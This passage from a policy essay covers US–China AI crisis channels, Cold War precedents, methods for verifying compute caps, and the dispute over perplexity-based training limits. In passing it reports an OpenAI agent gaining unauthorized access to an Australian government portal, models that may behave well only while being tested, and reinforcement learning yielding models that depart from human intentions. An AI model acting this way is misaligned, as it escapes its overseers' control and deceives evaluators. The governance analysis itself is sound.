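On the Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent saw no contradiction because he thought a rule about humans in military operations had nothing to do with competition. He also described the American technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing might understandably draw a different conclusion. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name the new curbs among the things that could test the improvement in relations. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes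 linger* (2026) also reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The chip restrictions probably affect how much frontier AI China can build more than the dialogue does. The United States imposes them unilaterally, so they require no commitment from China, but they also give China a reason to keep its computing capacity secret.

The presidents were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), American officials had been planning the summit as a setting for that meeting since at least July. As of 5 December, the presidents were expected to discuss mainly tariffs there.

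### What an alert would mean

The two governments have not said what kind of incident would require an alert. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, since the company was American and the victim Australian. A narrow threshold would leave out early signs of a new danger. With a broad one, officials could receive so many alerts that they stopped reading them carefully, and each government would also worry about revealing weaknesses in its own companies' models.

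It is equally unclear who would send or receive an alert. The Treasury leads the American side of the dialogue, but it does not run AI tests or military operations. The companies that detect most incidents would have to tell their own government first. California's SB 53 normally gives them 15 days to report to the state, which is far too long in a crisis.

The published texts also set no deadline for a reply, no duty to share evidence and no procedure for a joint investigation. Those details affect how much a warning is worth, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI agent on American servers disrupts a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, Washington would send an alert 90 percent of the time. If it was deliberate, Washington would still claim it was an accident half the time. Bayes' rule, the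 standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the attack was deliberate if an alert arrives:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19

The alert lowers Chinese suspicion only from 30 to 19 percent, because a guilty government would often send one too. If an alert had to include server records that are hard to fake, so that only 5 percent of deliberate attacks came with a convincing alert, suspicion would fall to about 2 percent.

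The channel could also do harm. In the original example, suspicion would rise to 68 percent if no alert came, since an innocent government would usually have sent one. But an innocent government could fail to send an alert because the two sides had different ideas about which incidents to report, or because the responsible official was asleep, and the other side could mistake its silence for guilt.

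The military understanding has a similar gap. An officer is "involved" whether they approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds or study it for an hour. A government could show its training manuals or demonstrate a control system, but it could not easily prove that its forces would use the same system in a war. A more convincing demonstration would expose the command systems that the government most wants to protect.

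### Hotlines and Incidents at Sea

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Lawfare) that the Soviet ambassador in Washington depended on a telegraph company's messenger and could only hope he would not stop on the way.

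The short memorandum that established the hotline in June 1963 specified the teletype machines, the cable route and a backup radio link. It made each government responsible for keeping its end working and delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line constantly. The hotline could not prevent either side from lying, and the memorandum did not limit any weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. Nobody can know whether they would have reacted dangerously, but the message answered an urgent question with very little effort. Ruhl adds that leaders also used the line after the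 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though it did not reverse the invasion.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further, because it changed what crews were supposed to do. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been shadowing each other closely, and sometimes collided. Under the agreement, they had to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and avoid aiming guns or shining searchlights at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to review incidents. By a commonly cited American count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations cannot explain the whole decline, because relations improved in the early 1970s but were bad again by the early 1980s.

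| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Urgent messages between leaders | Safe conduct at sea, with regular reviews | Communication about AI incidents |
| Published detail | Equipment, routes and delivery | Specific actions to take and avoid | Almost none |
| Could the other side see the conduct? | Messages only | Yes, from its own ships and aircraft | Only if the effects reached it |
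| Legally binding? | Yes | Yes | No |

The naval agreement had an advantage over an AI channel because both crews witnessed the same incident and were endangered by it. An AI system can fail inside a data centre without anyone abroad noticing. Still, the annual reviews by working professionals would be easy to copy, and specialists could discuss past incidents without waiting for a crisis.

### Does Beijing answer?

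A crisis channel is of little use if nobody answers, and China has a poor record of answering in the first hours and days after a shock. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that crisis lines to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

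China may have reasons for not answering crisis calls. Officials often cannot speak until the top leadership has settled on a position, and refusing a call can also be a form of protest. In 2023 the defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They argue that the United States might operate more aggressively near China if it thought a phone call could resolve any accident.

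The record is better for calls and meetings arranged in advance. Chinese generals took calls from America's top general, Mark Milley, in October 2020 and January 2021, when American officials thought Beijing feared an attack. The two militaries have also held talks on maritime safety, on and off, since 1998. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use those talks as a model for AI and argue that such meetings can last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking also came with a hotline, but the agreement still broke down.

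The United States has not been a dependable partner either, since the Geneva channel ended with a change of government in Washington.

This record suggests that an AI channel should depend as little as possible on live conversation. A written alert with technical evidence could be useful even if the recipient did not reply for a day. It would work better if a named office on each side had standing permission to receive it, and if the staff of those offices had already practised with invented incidents.

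### Necessary first step or substitute for limits?

Lonergan describes the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She states that they do not restrain either country's AI development, include no verification or enforcement, and are not arms control. By that standard, the dialogue could succeed by preventing a single dangerous misunderstanding, even if neither country slowed its AI development.

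The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, makes a related case in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), whose full title adds that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly and Beall), two people who had held unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing present such quiet preparation as the foundation for serious talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believes that nothing can replace direct contact between governments, however modest at first (Sullivan).

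Others want the talks to deal with the speed of AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss this in September, and Amodei argued that stricter regulation of frontier development would require cooperation with China. Neither government's published account mentions any such discussion. People who think the main danger lies in what the companies are building may consider a channel for reporting accidents irrelevant. It could even do harm by giving leaders something to announce and so reducing the pressure for a limit. Some American officials valued CORRTEX in the 1980s for much the same reason.

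Some supporters of the dialogue value it because it contains no limits. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours talks and crisis channels but warns against any drift towards enforceable restrictions, which it argues would let other countries catch up. It points out that two binding agreements, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, also began with talks.

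The argument that dialogue replaces limits is weaker because no limit was available. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September and rejected global regulation in November, so the likely alternative to the dialogue was another period without talks. But the evidence that talks lead to limits is mixed. Cooperation on ozone research was followed by binding cuts within a few years, while the scientists who designed a network for monitoring nuclear tests waited two decades for a treaty. R Street's two examples illustrate a different problem, cheating that the other parties could not reliably detect.

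## Which AI commitments could be checked

Some AI commitments would be much easier to breach secretly than others. Foreign satellites can photograph a large data centre, for example, but they can't show what its chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore says inspectors would have to confirm both that a state had truthfully described what its declared AI chips were doing and that it had no undeclared chips doing something else.

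### What inspectors would need to know

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips, which run for months in large data centres. To check a cap on training compute, inspectors would need to know where those chips are and roughly what they are being used for. They would need both because a registry of chips would not reveal a forbidden training run, and perfect records from one data centre would not reveal the existence of a second data centre.

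Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three problems with checking a promise to test models before release: making sure the developer releases the same model that was tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and having a test that measures the danger. Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed part of the hardware, which lets one side test the other's model without either seeing the other's material, though a determined government might still break into it. Measuring the danger is a scientific problem, and it may be getting worse. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects models to become better at recognizing tests, so a dangerous model might behave well only while being tested.

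Deployment is harder to watch because a copied model can run in many places at once. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one heavily guarded data centre and monitoring that building closely. This would not work for open-weight models.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors could follow new chips fairly easily because very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each AI chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

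Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, used public records and satellite images to locate sites holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites and had no secret intelligence, so governments could do better. Still, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

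Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting declared sites immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Future chips could also be built to help verify their location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheater could delay the reply but not speed it up. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, because anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else.

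Export controls could provide a trial of methods for checking AI commitments. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centres and audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply to customers, and suggests that such methods could later support treaties. But if Chinese officials first encounter these tools as a way to enforce American restrictions, they may be slow to trust them in an agreement.

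Governments would rely mainly on satellites, power records and intelligence to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Whether that is good enough depends on how large a training run the agreement allows. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸. Dividing the agreement's cap on total operations by that rate gives the number of seconds a site just too small to detect would need to reach the cap.

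| Cap on training operations | Time a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 9½ months |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in checking a cap of 10²⁷ operations, but very little in checking a cap of 10²⁴. Newer chips shorten all these times because they do more work for the same power. A cheater might also link several hidden sites.

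Electricity records are of limited use for detecting AI training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of power. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for this method.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the work a data centre reports with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors confirm records covering 70 million of them. The other 2 million hours could have supplied about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too few for a secret run of 10²⁵ operations within the month but enough for one of 10²⁴. A cheater could also spread a larger run over the unaccounted hours of several months.

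Inspectors could confirm a developer's training records by repeating part of the work. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training. An inspector who has two successive saved versions, along with the training data and code, can rerun the training steps between them and check whether the first version turns into the second. But the inspector's computer would then hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

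Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes using devices called network taps to record the data that chips exchange. Each side would then supply computers it trusts, which would repeat the work, and the two sides would compare results under controls that keep the details confidential. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) makes a related proposal to monitor the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to trust the individual chips. Neither method would find an undeclared data centre.

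In some cases inspectors might be able to verify a limit on training by checking the connections between chips, without seeing the code or the computation. When many chips train a model together, they have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer users' questions largely on its own. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The site could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently train a large model.

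Chips might eventually count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to stop a government from falsifying the counts. A more secure design would put a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for such chips to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

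Rivals would also have to trust the new hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the device could lock if the two processors disagreed. They also propose thoroughly testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheater slipped in *n* compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and almost 100 percent for 10,000, but only 0.1 percent for a single device. Sampling could therefore deter a cheater who needed many compromised devices for a secret training cluster, but not a spy who needed only one to steal a model.

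Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence. Engineers and managers may reveal a secret project sooner than any of the devices, though each layer could in principle reveal a breach by itself. If each layer missed half of all breaches, independently of the others, all six would miss only one breach in 64. Real layers would be less independent, since a state that intimidated its engineers would weaken at least two of them at once. Staff may also keep quiet for years, as they did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

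| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Possible soon, if manufacturers cooperate | Number and location of chips |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | In use, but imprecise | Few |
| On-site inspection | Missing or moved chips, or a site that should be switched off | Usable now | Layout, equipment and security of the site |
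| Repeating recorded work | False descriptions of a training run | Needs research and trusted computers | Code, data and weights, unless protected |
| Network taps | Work that does not match the declaration | Designs exist, but need testing | The same, unless protected |
| Chips that report their own use | Work above a permitted amount | Probably more than five years | Little in theory, but a hidden flaw could expose a great deal |
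| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any breach | Usable now | Anything the staff know |

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are also fairly hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Both conclusions are engineering judgements, and no state has yet tried to defeat a working system. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

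### The 2026 paper on US–China verification

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, twelve American, Chinese and other researchers published a paper on how the two countries might verify AI commitments. Shih and colleagues begin with lessons from past cooperation and then consider how broad goals could become "concrete, checkable claims". The statement "This data centre trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations in March" is such a claim, although checking it would be difficult, while "AI must remain under human control" is only a broad goal.

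Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches that could complement one another. Judging by their names, the first seems to rely on people who inspect and audit, the second on technical evidence that others can recheck, and the third on chips or data centres built to make checking possible. If so, a state could begin with oversight and add the others as the tools improved.

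Shih and colleagues propose cautious next steps: research on tools that both countries could trust, tests of those tools, and discussions with public authorities and companies. They acknowledge that some methods are much more mature than others and leave open which arrangements both governments would accept. The paper is evidence that experts from the two countries can describe the problem in common terms, but it is weaker evidence that either government is ready to admit inspectors.

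A natural next step would be a joint trial in which each side checks the other's training of a small model with no military or commercial value. Each could bring its own instruments to the other's site, as in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The trial would show both sides what the instruments reveal besides compliance.

Such work has some support in both countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University's security research centre, Dong calls for rigorous tests before release and records that reveal tampering. Dong also notes that cryptography can prove some facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights. On the American side, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools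 for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Which breaches would be visible from outside?

The table ranks six real or proposed commitments by how easily outsiders could see a breach without inspectors or special access. The order is a rough judgement.

| Commitment | Status | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a safety framework | Company pledge, Seoul, 2024 | Whether the company published it |
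| 2. Keep training runs below a very high compute cap | Proposed | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| 3. Test models before release | Company pledges, and a possible topic for US–China talks | The release and some of the model's abilities, but not the earlier tests |
| 4. Notify the other government of AI incidents | US–China channel, announced in September 2026 | Only incidents whose effects reach them |
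| 5. Keep a model's perplexity above a limit | Proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist in November 2026 | Only what the developer publishes |
| 6. Involve humans in military decisions | Reported by the United States in November 2026, unconfirmed by China | Almost nothing, even after an attack |

Different wording could change this ranking. If developers had to give their test results to a foreign institute before each release, a release without results would be an obvious breach, and the testing rule would rank near the top. The compute cap would rank lower if governments set it so low that a hidden site could exceed it.

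Domestic law can provide part of the access needed to check commitments. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's SB 53 gives public bodies powers to check what companies disclose. Those checks would reassure the Chinese government only if it trusted the Californian officials or could see their findings.

Clearer wording would do less to make the military rule checkable. Sandia National Laboratories proposed in 2025 that the United States open an official dialogue with China on military AI, building on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Such a dialogue could settle what "involved" means, but a breach would still be hard to detect.

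### The dispute over perplexity

A limit also needs a measure that rises when a model becomes more dangerous. Training compute used to be a fairly good one. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now give a model much of its ability in other ways, by using another model to teach it or by training it to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Official counts often leave out some of the compute these methods use.

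On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity instead. This measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

perplexity = e^loss

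A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower figures mean better predictions.

Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" as the loss fell to between about 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

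Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that a limit based on it counts improvements in pretraining efficiency. A more efficient pretraining method lowers a model's perplexity without raising its compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes comments from an employee of the evaluation group METR, who made much the same point.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor limit.

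Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A rule barring models below a certain loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

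Kaplan's second reason is that developers could easily game the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

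Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.77 and 0.59. The second model looks much closer to the limit although it is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that neither model had seen in training.

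Gaming is the most serious objection to a perplexity limit in an agreement between rival states. A company that has published its models' losses for years might find it awkward to explain a sudden deterioration, but a government could show inspectors a weakened model. Inspectors would need training records to tell whether it was the real one, so the limit would still require much of the same verification as a compute cap.

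Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants more attention to the share of model-building work that AI does. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry people, but they are harder to check because they depend on tests that a developer could train a model to fail, or on records of a company's internal research. Using several measures together would make them harder to game, but would give states more to argue about.

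### Proposals for binding limits

No government has proposed a treaty limiting frontier AI in enough detail to be verified, but researchers have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training, tracked chips and restricted dangerous research. People could keep using current AI systems.

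The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At the rate used earlier, 100 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about nine and a half months. An ordinary office building could supply the roughly 100 kilowatts they would use, so satellites would be almost no help in finding them. The draft therefore depends on finding nearly all existing chips and moving them to monitored sites.

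Among the other designs Ansari describes, one would combine an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, a "Global Compute Pause Button", would use chip registries and licences that the hardware enforces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that members could share safe uses of AI as a reward for joining, much as the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology.

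Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors and six included satellite surveillance. Overall, though, the proposals focused more on controlling chips that inspectors already know about than on finding the rest.

A treaty would also need a rule for when to relax its limits. Finke judges rules by whether they track the danger, respect national sovereignty, are easy to verify and have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could prepare in advance to race once it passed. An expert council could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its conclusions. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and ranks ease of verification third. This ranking may undervalue rules that neither of two rivals could dispute.

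### Objections and replies

Algorithmic progress could make any fixed compute cap obsolete. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that requires 10²⁷ operations today would require about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four. The hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to train the model with today's methods, about eleven months with those available in two years, and about five weeks with those available in four.

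States could lower the cap as methods improve, but the agreement would then cover more sites, including smaller ones. They could also restrict the research itself, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, but research is much harder to observe than chips. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include monitoring where AI researchers work, which many scientists would find intolerable.

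Hidden sites are another difficulty, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the forbidden scale shrinks. But they argue that states that reliably tracked all new chips would have to search for hidden ones only at the start. Existing chips would then matter less as they aged, unless better algorithms made up for it. Some hiding places may also be impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether a state could build underwater data centers on the scale that frontier training requires.

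*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, accepts the sceptics' point that many of the verification tools do not exist yet. It concludes that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can check that a building is switched off without knowing anything about its software. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so the lack of them makes an agreement much more expensive but not impossible.

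However, waiting for the new hardware could make an agreement harder to start. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated at about the time the hardware is ready. If more countries learned to make advanced chips, inspectors would have more factories to watch.

The last objection is that transparency can come at the expense of security. One data centre may train commercial models, analyse intelligence and serve the armed forces, so an inspector who checks one activity may learn about the others. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls monitoring computing resources "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power supplies are visible but inspectors would still need logs of how the centres are used.

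Cryptography can partly solve this problem. An article in Lawfare explains that one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct without revealing the data. If the program checks only whether a training run exceeded the cap, the other side learns only yes or no. This is close to the ideal inspector in Coe and Vaynman's model.

But the proof covers only the data the state feeds into the program. Inspectors would still need cameras, site visits and tamper-resistant hardware to establish that the records came from the real chips and that no other chips existed. Baker and colleagues add that verification equipment could itself become a source of power, particularly if the same device could switch off another country's chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A government that depended on AI for its defence might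 still refuse to install a switch that foreigners could help to operate.
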